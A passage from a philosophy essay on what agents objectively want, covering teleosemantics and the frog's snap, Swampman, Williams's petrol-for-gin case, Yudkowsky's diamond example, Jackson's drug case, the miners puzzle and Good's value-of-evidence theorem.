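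*Truth* (Gamester 2017) describes a game show that helps clarify what the accident is. The host puts a cheque for a million pounds in box X, and the contestant wins it by choosing that box. Alison chooses X and wins. When Callum plays, someone secretly moves the cheque to box Y. He chooses X, but an eccentric billionaire in the audience loves box X and is so pleased with his choice that she gives him a million pounds. We can explain why Callum chose X and why choosing X made him rich, but it is a coincidence that the action he expected to make him rich did so.

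This distinction helps us judge what an agent wants, because it keeps us from reading too much into a lucky outcome. But it may again be circular as a definition of content. González de Prado Salas asks how we can identify accidental successes without already knowing what the agent's thoughts are about. We cannot identify them by their rarity, since some errors are common. We call the passenger lucky because we know that he has the wrong time in mind.

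Nanay replies with a weaker claim. He says that the correctness of a mental state makes success more likely without guaranteeing it, and that this link determines the content only of states that directly guide movement. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent its position, size and weight, and getting these right makes her more likely to pick it up whatever else she believes. These states are not beliefs. Nanay describes people who learn to throw a basketball accurately while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left. When they take the goggles off, they miss again, even though they know where the basket is. So correcting an agent's beliefs will not always correct what it does.

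This restriction excludes the passenger's belief about the timetable from the theory, so it avoids the objection without answering it. The restricted theory does cover the frog, but it doesn't help much. Nanay considers a woman who wants to slap Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. The state that guides her hand represents where his face is and which way it is turned, but not who he is. By the same reasoning, the state that guides the frog's tongue represents where the thing is and how it is moving, but not whether it is a fly or a pellet.

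### Teleosemantics

Teleosemantics uses the frog's evolutionary history to determine what its mental states represent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories derive content from biological functions, and a trait's function is usually taken to be whatever natural selection favoured it for. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A heart that cannot pump still has this function, so we can say it is failing. In the same way, a mental state can have the function of representing something and still misrepresent it. This resembles the design stance, with natural selection in place of a designer.

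This is hard to apply to the frog. Jerry Fodor argued that if flies and small, dark, moving things nearly always went together in the frog's habitat, snapping at either was equally useful, so we cannot tell from evolution which of the two the frog detects. The standard answer is that selection is causal. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. In the frog's case, however, both properties had a causal role. Its ancestors' eyes responded to small, dark, moving things, this helped them catch those things, and eating them provided nourishment. Natural selection favoured the whole sequence, so we still have to decide which part determines the content.

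Ruth Millikan looks at the system that *uses* the signal from the frog's eye, which is the system for catching prey. She asks what had to be true on the past occasions when using the signal helped such systems survive and spread. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the signal means that frog food is there, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. The signal can mean this without having been reliable, as long as it was right often enough to be worth using.

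Karen Neander looks at the system that *produces* the signal. A frog's eye cannot detect nutrients, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for responding to them. It responds to a certain appearance. Things that looked this way were usually nutritious, which explains why the response was useful, but nutrition is not part of what the signal means. On her account, the signal means roughly "something small, dark and moving", so it is correct when the frog sees a pellet. The frog can still make mistakes, as when one with damage to part of its brain tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

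Fred Dretske's view is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The encyclopedia illustrates this with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which pull them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacteria can lead them up to their deaths. This is a mistake if the magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly. In 1986, Dretske concluded that the states of such a simple creature have no determinate content, and that a creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting something before we can say that it represents that thing. By this standard, a frog that can learn to find food by new signs makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet, but for a frog that can't, there is no answer to whether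 the snap is a mistake. Dretske later dropped the requirement for having content at all, but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

The magnets raise the same problem as the thermostat, and Neander has a plausible solution. The eye responds to light in order to respond to the object that reflects it, and not the other way round, so the signal is about the object. We could likewise say that a thermostat responds to its sensor in order to respond to the room. But that is true of the thermostat because of what its designers were trying to do.

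These disagreements are far from settled. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to meet Fodor's objection and reports a consensus that none is convincing. Still, Millikan and Neander may conflict less over the frog's preferences than over its perceptions. A frog could correctly see the pellet as something small, dark and moving, and still want food. Its snap would then fail without any error in perception. David Papineau's theory, which starts from desires, seems at first to support this reading. For Papineau, a desire is for the effect that it has the biological purpose of producing, and hunger has the purpose of getting the animal fed. But he also thinks that content is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires, and a frog may be one of them.

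### Swampman

Teleosemantics makes an agent's wants depend on its past. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical replica of himself that forms when particles collide by chance. Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a teleological theory none of his parts has a function and he has no beliefs or desires. If he reaches for a cup of coffee and finds it empty, on this view he has not made a mistake, because he did not want coffee or believe that there was any.

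Some defenders of teleosemantics try to weaken the intuition that this is absurd. Dretske imagines a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a replica of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure anything, so it would be a mistake to call it broken, though we might be tempted to. Perhaps we make the same mistake when we say that Swampman wants coffee. Millikan and Neander add that intuitions cannot settle what beliefs and desires are. Before people knew any chemistry, they would have called any liquid that looked and tasted like water "water", and they could have been wrong.

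The junkyard car is a good argument about functions but a weaker one about wants. Nothing happens to the car when its gauge fails to move, whereas Swampman would look into the cup and make more coffee. Someone deciding whether to offer him his first cup would surely not need to know his ancestry. On Whyte's account, he could want coffee from the first moment, because the account depends on what would end the desire and reinforce the behaviour, and Swampman has the same dispositions as Davidson. On versions of teleosemantics that count learning as a kind of selection, he might begin to acquire wants after a few cups.

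### Sweet things and a designer's purpose

Swampman seems to have wants that serve no function. Human tastes are a more ordinary case, because a taste can have a function while the person wants something else. Suppose that a liking for sweetness spread among our ancestors because sweet things were usually ripe fruit, which supplied energy that was hard to come by. A woman who has read the label buys a diet drink because it is sweet and contains almost no energy. If her desire is for whatever made it useful to her ancestors, the drink frustrates it. But the drink is exactly what she wanted, and she has no false beliefs about it, whereas we could suppose that the frog misidentified the pellet.

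Her neighbour eats biscuits every evening, which is bad for his health. His liking for sweet things still supplies energy, as it did for his ancestors, but it no longer helps him survive. As with the frog, whether the liking is performing its function depends on which of these effects we choose as its function. He may well want to be healthy more than he wants biscuits, but that would depend on how much he cares about each, which we could not learn from the history of his sweet tooth. The encyclopedia raises the same problem for Papineau with the example of people who want sex but not babies.

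Paul Pietroski's invented animals, the kimu, are a more extreme case. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation made some of them able to see red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to look at something red, such as the sunrise, and so they happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu means that there are fewer snorf this way, and Millikan accepts this result. Carolyn Price defends it on the grounds that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than looking at red things. But Pietroski points out that if we planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would run to join them. They may never have seen a snorf. It would be kind to stop them, and they might thank us if they understood the danger, but because they also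 want to live, not because they had been looking for a place without snorf.

This doesn't refute teleosemantics as a theory of content. Many versions use selection to explain only the content of simple concepts, and let people combine these into new desires, including ones that don't help them survive. Evolution might then explain why the woman's desire is about sweetness, without implying that she wants the energy that sweetness used to indicate. The mistake is to treat the function of a desire as what the person who has it is trying to get.

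The same is true when there is a real designer. Suppose that a couple encourage their daughter to love cooking so that she will take over their restaurant. She grows up to love cooking but hate running a restaurant, and she takes a job in someone else's kitchen. Her love of cooking has not done what her parents intended, but she is not confused, and telling her why they encouraged it would not reveal that she had really wanted the restaurant. Their plan is some evidence about what she wants, since they tried to shape her wants and partly succeeded. We can treat an owner's purpose as a thermostat's preference without much risk, because the thermostat has no wants of its own that could conflict with that purpose. The daughter does have wants of her own, so we have to look at what she would choose once she knew the facts.

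## The man who takes petrol for gin: correcting beliefs and keeping ends

The facts might show the daughter that she was wrong about a particular kitchen, but it is hard to see how they could show that she was wrong to love cooking. The classic source for this view is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume holds that a desire or an emotion (he calls both "passions") does not represent anything. Someone who is angry is in a certain condition, just as he might be thirsty or more than five feet tall, and a condition cannot be false. So we can call a passion unreasonable only when a false judgment comes with it. The person may be reacting to something that does not exist, like a householder who is afraid of a burglar when the noise downstairs is only the cat, or he may be wrong about causes and effects and so choose means that will not get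 him what he wants. Even then, Hume says, the judgment is unreasonable rather than the passion.

Hume thinks that our passions give way as soon as we see that they rest on a mistake. He might long for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, but if someone convinces him that it isn't, his longing stops. This seems too optimistic, since plenty of nervous passengers believe the statistics on air safety and are frightened anyway. But we can correct a judgment on someone's behalf without predicting that his feelings will follow. Hume also does not correct people's ends, however foolish, because he thinks it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good.

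### Wanting gin and drinking petrol

The philosopher Bernard Williams developed a modern version of this view in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

In Williams's general view, a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve one of his motives, which include his loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as his desires. In the simplest version, he has a reason to do whatever will satisfy one of his desires. We could instead say he has a reason to do whatever he *believes* will satisfy one. If the bottle contains gin, he has a reason to drink it on both versions, but if it contains petrol, he has a reason only on the second.

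Williams thinks it is odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. But if he drinks it, we can explain this by saying that he wanted gin and thought this was gin, which is the same kind of explanation we would give if he had been right. This might suggest that he did have a reason. Williams denies that he did, because he wants an account of reasons to be about a person's rationality, and not just about why he acted. A person should be able to discover his reasons by deliberating, and deliberation can show him that a belief is false and that he had no reason to do what he planned.

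Williams therefore adds a condition. A desire D gives a person no reason to do something if either:

- D exists only because of a false belief, or
- his belief that the act is relevant to satisfying D is false.

Both clauses fit the man with the petrol, depending on how we describe his desire, and the two descriptions call for different corrections. If D is the desire to drink what is in this bottle, he has it only because he thinks the bottle contains gin, so we should discard it. If D is the desire to drink gin, it does not depend on any mistake, but he is wrong to think that drinking from this bottle will satisfy it, so we should keep the desire and look for another way to satisfy it.

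The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes what favours an act, what motivates the agent, and what explains the act. In its example, Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is innocent, so her supposed infidelity cannot favour killing her, although Othello's belief in it helps to explain why he does. The same distinction applies to the man who takes petrol for gin, and Williams adds that he acts rationally relative to his false belief.

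Williams still thinks that reasons and explanations are connected. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, defends an interpretation on which believing that a fact is a reason for you to act means believing that it would explain why you acted if you deliberated soundly. The fact that the bottle contains petrol does not explain anything the man is doing now, but if he knew it, it would explain why he put the glass down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) concludes that he already has a reason *not* to drink the petrol, because he would be motivated not to if he realised what it was.

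### Why correct facts and not values?

If we correct the man's beliefs, we should be able to explain why we do not also correct his values. His doctor might think he shouldn't want gin either. Williams (1995), in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, restates his view that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the conclusion to do it "by a sound deliberative route" from the motivations he already has. He counts getting the facts right as part of sound deliberation, but not prudence or morality. He justifies this on the grounds that every rational deliberator has a general interest in being correctly informed.

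Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, finds two problems with this argument. First, Williams demands an argument from anyone who claims that all rational people are committed to morality, but he gives none for his own claim that they all have an interest in the truth. Second, even if they do have this interest, it would follow only that they have a reason to become informed, not that sound deliberation requires it. Similarly, if all rational people wanted to look at great works of art, that would not show that they must be looking at one to deliberate soundly. Sobel agrees with Williams that sound deliberation requires correct facts and thinks there is a better argument for this, but he does not give one in the paper.

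A simpler argument may work for objective preference. The man wants to drink gin, not merely to believe that he is drinking it. His desire therefore makes the contents of the bottle important, whether or not he cares about the truth in general. It does not make the prudence of drinking gin important. If he also wants to be healthy, that is another of his ends, and we should give it the weight he gives it.

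Williams contrasts the petrol case with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. They would still say so even if they knew that no amount of deliberation from his own motives could lead him to enlist. Williams calls this an "external" reason and thinks it very plausible that all claims about such reasons are false. Many philosophers disagree, but even if Owen does have a reason to enlist, it does not follow that he wants to.

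### Keeping the utilities and correcting the credences

Williams points out that we can have a reason to do something and stronger reasons not to do it, so his condition is not enough to rank the man's options. To rank them, we need to know how much the man cares about each outcome.

The simplest definition of objective preference is to keep the agent's utility function, replace his false credences with the facts, and rank the acts again. If s\* is the actual state of the world, then:

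Objective value of act a = U(outcome of a in s\*)

This is the expected utility formula with a probability of 1 for the actual state and 0 for all the others. (When nobody knows the actual state, we need some other probabilities, and it is a separate question which ones to use.) Suppose the man gives drinking gin a utility of 10, drinking nothing 0 and drinking petrol −100, and his credence that the bottle contains gin is 0.99:

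| | Expected utility by his credences | Value given the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Drink it | 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9 | −100 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 |

He subjectively prefers to drink it and objectively prefers to leave it, although his utilities are the same in both columns. Drinking would have the higher expected utility even if he were less confident, as long as his credence in gin stayed above 10/11, or about 0.91.

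The definition works here because we assigned utilities to drinking gin and drinking petrol. If we had asked the man what he wanted while he was holding the bottle, we might have assigned a utility of 10 to "drinking what is in this bottle". If we kept that number, we would conclude that he really prefers the petrol. So we need both of Williams's clauses. Before we correct the probabilities, we have to remove any utility that comes only from a false belief.

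The definition also makes caution look pointless. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons for action describes someone who does not know how thin the ice is. He has a subjective reason to go carefully, but if the ice is in fact solid, he may have no objective reason to. Similarly, suppose the man could sniff the glass before drinking, and that the bother lowers his utility by 0.5. By his own credences, sniffing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 9.4, which is better than drinking straight away. But given the facts, sniffing is worth −0.5, which is worse than leaving the glass alone, because the calculation already includes what he would learn. Objective preference is retrospective, like the verdict that the doctor was wrong to recommend the vaccine, so it would be unfair to criticise someone merely for failing to act on it.

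The definition also fails to limit which facts count. Suppose there is some real gin in the cupboard behind the man, where he has not thought of looking. Given the facts, opening the cupboard is worth nearly 10, so he objectively prefers to open it, which seems right. But suppose someone has also dropped a winning lottery ticket outside a station across town. He would much rather have the prize than a drink, so the definition has the strange implication that, while he is making himself a gin and tonic, he objectively prefers to leave immediately for the station.

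Williams accepts that we can have reasons we do not know about, but says that the unknown fact's relevance to our actions must be "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise, we should say only that we *would* have a reason if we knew the fact. He does not say exactly where the limit is, but thinks it must be closely connected with when a person's ignorance helps explain what he does. We would explain why the man drank petrol by saying that he did not know what was in the bottle, but we would not normally explain why he was making a drink by saying that he did not know about a lottery ticket. We could make the definition similarly cautious by ranking only the acts he is choosing between, or correcting only the beliefs he is acting on. But the first restriction would exclude the cupboard, and it is not always clear which beliefs someone is acting on.

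### Fred's diamond

The definition specifies what a person wants, but not what someone else should do about it. Yudkowsky's diamond example, mentioned earlier, addresses the second question. Fred wants the diamond and asks a helper for box A, but the helper knows the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, while his volition, roughly what he would want if he knew better, is for box B. In a case this simple, a person's volition is the same as his objective preference.

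Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what is wrong with just giving Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed, when box B would have made him happier. He will later wish he had chosen B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for A only because he guessed it was the right one. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

These descriptions do not always agree. If the helper put a convincing glass copy in box A, Fred might be delighted with it and never regret his choice, but he would still not have the diamond he wanted. The other two descriptions can also disagree. Suppose the boxes are part of a guessing game and Fred is too honest to play if he knows the answer. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen neither box, but a lucky guess of B would have given him just what he wanted. Keeping his utilities and correcting the credences gives the right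 answer here, while asking what he would choose if he knew does not, because only the first method evaluates a guess made by the real, ignorant Fred.

Yudkowsky says the helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, or hand him B. The helper could also destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond from B to A, or let Fred make a mistake so that he learns to be more careful with boxes in future. If Fred cares only about getting this diamond, all the options that get it to him are equally good.

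But Fred may also value choosing for himself. This is not a false belief, so we should keep it along with his other ends. Suppose the diamond is worth 10 to him, and he adds the value of choosing for himself whenever he gets the box he chose:

| What the helper does | If choosing is worth 4 | If choosing is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives him box A, as he asked | 4 | 12 |
| Hands him box B without asking | 10 | 10 |
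| Tells him where the diamond is and lets him choose | 14 | 22 |

Telling Fred the truth is best in both cases, so helping him conflicts with respecting his choice only if the helper cannot tell him or he will not listen. What he objectively prefers then depends on how much he values choosing for himself. If that is worth 12 to him, he objectively prefers to get the empty box. (If he wanted to find the diamond without any hints, telling him would also deprive him of something he values.) Moving the diamond to box A is harder to evaluate. Fred gets both the diamond and the box he asked for, but if he wants his results to depend on his own judgment, the helper has taken that away and left him falsely believing that he guessed correctly.

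Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks people are bad at working out what others would want and too inclined to interfere in their lives. These are good reasons for a helper to hold back, but they do not show that Fred wants an empty box. Yudkowsky does not apply the same rule to a genie. If a genie explained why Fred's wish was dangerous, then granted it anyway when Fred angrily told it to follow orders, Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred that genie would not be helping him.

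The stakes matter for human helpers too. If the man with the petrol is about to drink and there is no time to explain, someone should knock the glass out of his hand. Even if making his own choice is worth 12 to him, being left to drink would be worth −88 overall, while losing the glass would be worth 0.

Yudkowsky also measures how far a volition is from the person's present self. A volition is at a short distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, at a medium distance if he would first need a lot of education and argument, and at a long distance if he would find it incomprehensible. This measure differs from Williams's limit on unknown facts. The lottery ticket is remote in Williams's sense because it has little to do with what the man is doing, but the volition to go and get it is at a short distance because he would agree as soon as he heard about it.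 Fred's volition for box B and the man's volition to avoid petrol are also at a short distance, and neither man would have to change what he wants for its own sake.

### Corrections that change what someone wants

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to murder a man called Steve. Fred says he decided this because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who does not hate anyone. If his hatred diminished, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, and says that this volition is at a medium distance.

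Fred has a false belief about his own motives, but correcting it need not change his mind. He might admit that he hates Steve and still want to kill him more than he wants to live up to his principles. If we keep his utilities, we have to say that he objectively prefers to kill Steve. Yudkowsky reaches a different answer by reducing Fred's hatred, which changes the utilities. He suggests that if people could routinely modify themselves, we would regard this as much like telling Fred where the diamond is. But telling Fred about the diamond only corrects his beliefs about the world, whereas reducing his hatred changes what he wants, even if he would welcome the change.

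More information about the world does not solve this problem. Hills reports in *Why Prefer a System of Desires* that the philosopher Michael Smith takes three requirements for full rationality from Williams: having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, and deliberating correctly. Smith worries that these may not deal with the effects of emotions like anger, unless correct deliberation already excludes them. If it does, correcting a person's deliberation involves changing his emotions as well as his reasoning.

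Learning an ordinary fact can sometimes change an end. When Othello kills Desdemona, he may want her death for its own sake. If we assign a high utility to her death and then correct his belief that she is unfaithful, the utility stays the same, and we have to say he objectively prefers to kill her. Williams's first clause avoids this conclusion, because Othello's desire depends on a false belief. We can also avoid it by treating the death of a faithful wife and the death of an unfaithful one as different outcomes, as we did with Florida in sunshine and Florida in a hurricane. Othello would presumably have said all along that killing a faithful wife was among the worst things he could do.

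This works only if the person already has a view about the more detailed outcome. Williams points out that someone may want something because he has not imagined clearly enough what it would be like, and may stop wanting it when he does. He may also come to want new things. Suppose a man has wanted for years to live on a remote island because he thinks of it as his kind of life, not because he expects to enjoy it. He knows how often the ferry runs and how dark the winters are. Then he seriously imagines a January there and finds that he no longer wants to go, although he has learned no new facts about the island. For Williams this can be a good result of deliberation, because he does not think of a person's motives as fixed in advance. But if we want to keep the man's utilities and correct only his credences, we have to decide whether to use his utilities from before or after he imagined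 that January.

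## A doctor choosing between drugs: which beliefs should replace the false ones

Correcting the beliefs of the man with the petrol was easy because we stipulated what was in the bottle. Often nobody knows all the relevant facts, so even if we keep an agent's utilities, we still have to decide which probabilities to combine them with. A 1991 example by the philosopher Frank Jackson shows how much that choice matters.

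Mason (2013) quotes the doctor case in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it but won't cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Suppose Jill assigns a utility of 10 to a cure, 8 to relief and −1000 to John's death. If we treat relief as certain with drug A, it has an expected utility of 8. Drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −495, so she prescribes A. But B is in fact the cure. If we keep her utilities and replace her credences with the facts, B has an expected utility of 10 and she objectively prefers it.

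Unlike the man with the petrol, Jill has no false beliefs about her options. She even knows that she does not objectively prefer A, because whichever drug is the cure would be better. But prescribing B or C for that reason would be reckless.

A second example has the same structure and simpler numbers. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take it from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Floodwater is threatening ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts will half fill and the lowest miner will drown. If the odds are even and utility is the number of miners saved, the choice looks like this:

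| | Miners in A (0.5) | Miners in B (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft unless their credence in one of the locations is above 0.9. They are certain that blocking neither is not the best act given the facts, so they cannot reach this answer by asking which act is most likely to be best. Kolodny and MacFarlane give the similar case of a driver at a blind junction. Very probably no car is coming, in which case speeding through would be best, but she still ought to slow down. As in the umbrella example, a ranking is not enough, so someone choosing on Jill's behalf needs to know her utilities, not just which drug she would prefer if she knew everything.

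### Four standards

We can put at least four kinds of probability into the expected-utility formula. The outcome standard gives the actual state a probability of 1. The chance standard uses objective chances, which exist whatever anyone thinks, like the chance that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour. The evidence standard uses the probabilities that the best available evidence supports, and the credence standard uses the agent's own degrees of belief.

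All four can differ. Suppose Jill is choosing between drug A and a new drug, D, which either cures the complaint or does nothing. Doing nothing has a utility of 0. D works by a random process and has a 0.6 chance of curing John. The published trials happened to go unusually well, so the evidence supports a probability of 0.9. Jill has misremembered the trials, so her credence that D would cure him is 0.5. If she gave him D, it would in fact work.

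| Standard | Probability that D works | Value of D | Value of A | Better drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 10 | 8 | D |
| Chance | 0.6 | 6 | 8 | A |
| Evidence | 0.9 | 9 | 8 | D |
| Credence | 0.5 | 5 | 8 | A |

Correcting Jill's memory of the trials would move her away from the drug with the better chances, because the trials were misleading. The outcome standard has a different problem if the process is really random and Jill never prescribes D, because there may then be no fact about whether D would have worked.

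In the miners case, the chance standard gives the same result as the outcome standard, because the miners are already in one of the shafts and the chance that they are in shaft A is therefore 1 or 0. The two standards differ only when something is still undecided. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) repeats Martin Peterson's example of King Carl of Sweden, who attacks a Russian army about ten times the size of his own and wins because a blizzard blinds the Russians. The outcome standard favours attacking, because the attack succeeded. But if the blizzard was still undecided and unlikely when Carl gave the order, the chance standard counts against attacking.

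### How each standard treats unreasonable beliefs

Suppose a rescuer dreams that the miners are in shaft A and wakes up 95% confident of it, although his evidence still favours neither shaft. The miners are actually in shaft B. Blocking A has an expected utility of 9.5 by his credences, compared with 9 for blocking neither. He should block neither if we go by his evidence, and B if we go by the facts.

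Philosophers have mostly debated these standards as accounts of what someone morally ought to do. Mason lists G. E. Moore, Fred Feldman and Julia Driver among the defenders of an objective "ought", which depends on what would actually be best. Feldman accepts the consequence that a doctor in Jill's position ought to prescribe the drug that would in fact cure the patient. *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (Graham 2021) also tentatively defends objectivism. On this view, the rescuer ought to block shaft B regardless of his dream, and so should a rescuer with perfectly reasonable credences.

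W. D. Ross held both this view and its opposite at different times. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, describes Ross's example of someone who has promised to return a book by Friday. In 1930, Ross thought that whether she does her duty depends only on whether the book arrives, not on how carefully she packed it. He treated carelessness as a separate moral fault. By 1939, H. A. Prichard had persuaded him that her duty depends on her own view of the situation, so she fulfils it by trying to get the book there. On Ross's later view, the rescuer ought to do whatever he thinks most suitable, so if he trusts his dream, he ought to block shaft A.

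Michael Zimmerman rejects both views in favour of the evidence standard. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his 2008 book *Living with Uncertainty* describes his variant of Jackson's case, in which drug A would be best for John, his doctor Jill believes B would be best, and the available evidence indicates C. Zimmerman thinks Jill ought to prescribe C. By the same standard, the rescuer ought to block neither shaft, whatever he dreamed.

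This is an attractive way to treat unreasonable beliefs, but Zimmerman admits that he cannot say exactly what makes evidence "available". For example, it is unclear whether a report on the miners' location counts if it is lying unopened in the rescuer's office. Mason discusses another problem, which the philosopher Holly Smith raised using the example of a doctor called Harry. Harry must choose among three treatments without knowing how likely any of them is to go wrong. At worst, the patient loses the use of a foot with the first, the left hand with the second and the right hand with the third. A colleague who knows the probabilities tells him only that the first treatment is not the best given those probabilities. Harry might still sensibly choose it because its worst outcome is the least bad. So the evidence standard can put an agent in the same position as Jill, who sensibly chooses a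 drug that she knows is not the best by the outcome standard.

According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, he significantly revised his view in response to Smith. *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation* says the new version depends on the evidence the agent has actually availed herself of, and objects that this has very troubling moral implications. The new version would at least exclude the unopened report.

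Jackson thinks a guide to action has to be present to the agent's mind. Mason reads him as combining Jill's actual beliefs, reasonable probabilities and the correct account of what is valuable, though she finds it unclear whether he means the probabilities Jill does assign or those she should assign given her beliefs. (For objective preference, we would replace the correct values with Jill's own utilities.) Mason objects that actual beliefs can be crazy, so it would be better to ask what a reasonable person would believe in Jill's circumstances. She doesn't require this person to be perfectly rational, partly because a perfectly rational person would not get into many of the situations real people face. Mason also mentions an account by Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies. It uses objective probabilities and is the closest of these views to the chance standard.

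Kolodny and MacFarlane treat what we ought to do as relative to an information state, so they do not choose a single standard. They model an information state as the set of possibilities that our knowledge leaves open. This is meant to solve a puzzle about the miners. It seems true that if the miners are in shaft A we ought to block A, and that if they are in shaft B we ought to block B. They must be in one or the other, so it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts. Yet we ought to block neither. On Kolodny and MacFarlane's account, the words "if the miners are in shaft A" add that fact to the information we are considering. Without the "if", we have to go back to what we know, so even if the miners are in A, we cannot conclude that we ought to block A.

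This means accepting that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", does not work for every sentence. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) proposes a more conventional theory of meaning that gives the same result. Sentences about preference may work in a similar way. It is true that B is the cure, and that if B is the cure, Jill prefers B, but relative to what she knows, she still prefers A.

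Kolodny and MacFarlane think that what an agent ought to do can depend on what she knows, but not on how confident she is of things she does not know. The rescuer's dream gives him no knowledge, so relative to his information he ought to block neither shaft. But if someone who knows where the miners are tells him, "No, you ought to block B", they think she is disagreeing with him rather than changing the subject.

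They also describe an adviser who knows more than the rescuers do. She does not know where the miners are, but she can see that the water will hit shaft A harder. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal off A, so all the water will go into B. If they block B, all the water will go into A. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way, and half the water will go into each shaft. Given what she knows, blocking A will save nine miners and each of the other acts has an expected utility of 5, so she advises them to block A. Nobody who knew all the facts would block A, because leaving both shafts open will save all ten miners if they are in A, and blocking B will save all ten if they are in B.

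With partial information, an agent may therefore prefer an act that she would not prefer in ignorance or with full information. We saw a similar danger with the passenger whose two errors about the time cancelled out. If objective preference means what the agent would prefer with *better* information, it will keep changing as the information improves, and it may not move steadily towards what she would prefer with full information.

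The evidence standard also fails in the petrol case if we use the agent's own evidence. It corrects unreasonable credences but not reasonable mistakes, so if the man had good evidence that the bottle contained gin, it implies that he objectively prefers to drink what is in it. The outcome standard therefore fits the ordinary claim that he "really" wanted to leave the bottle alone, and we can use evidence to estimate what that standard implies. But when we act for someone without knowing the facts, we should do what has the highest expected utility, even if we know that she would choose something else if she were fully informed. For example, a colleague standing in for Jill should prescribe drug A.

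### Why an agent should trust a better-informed self

Jill might wonder why her objective preferences should matter to her, since they depend on facts she does not have. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that gives part of an answer. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the theorem in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published a forerunner of Good's argument in 1931.

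Good's theorem is that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, as the agent herself calculates it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the proof and its assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility, both now and after she learns the evidence. When she learns that p is true, her new credence in any state s is her old credence in s given p, which is Cr(s and p) / Cr(p). The possible results of the observation form a partition, meaning that exactly one is true, and she will learn which. Looking does not itself reduce her utility or affect the states that her success depends on. She is sure of all this in advance. Her utilities must also stay the same.

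If she chooses now, she gets the expected utility of the best single act:

V(now) = max over acts a of [sum over states s of Cr(s) × U(a, s)]

If she looks first, she can choose the best act for each result p:

V(look) = sum over results p of Cr(p) × max over a of [sum over s of Cr(s given p) × U(a, s)]

Since Cr(p) × Cr(s given p) = Cr(s and p), this is the same as:

V(look) = sum over p of max over a of [sum over s of Cr(s and p) × U(a, s)]

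Let a\* be the best act without looking. For each result p, the best act is at least as good as a\*, because a\* is still one of her options. If she did a\* whatever the result, the terms would add up to V(now), because Cr(s and p) summed over all the results is Cr(s). So V(look) is at least as great as V(now). It is strictly greater if some result with a credence above 0 would make another act better than a\*.

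In the miners case, V(now) is 9. If the rescuers can find out which shaft the miners are in, they will block the right one either way, so V(look) is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Even before they look, the rescuers expect that looking will save one more miner.

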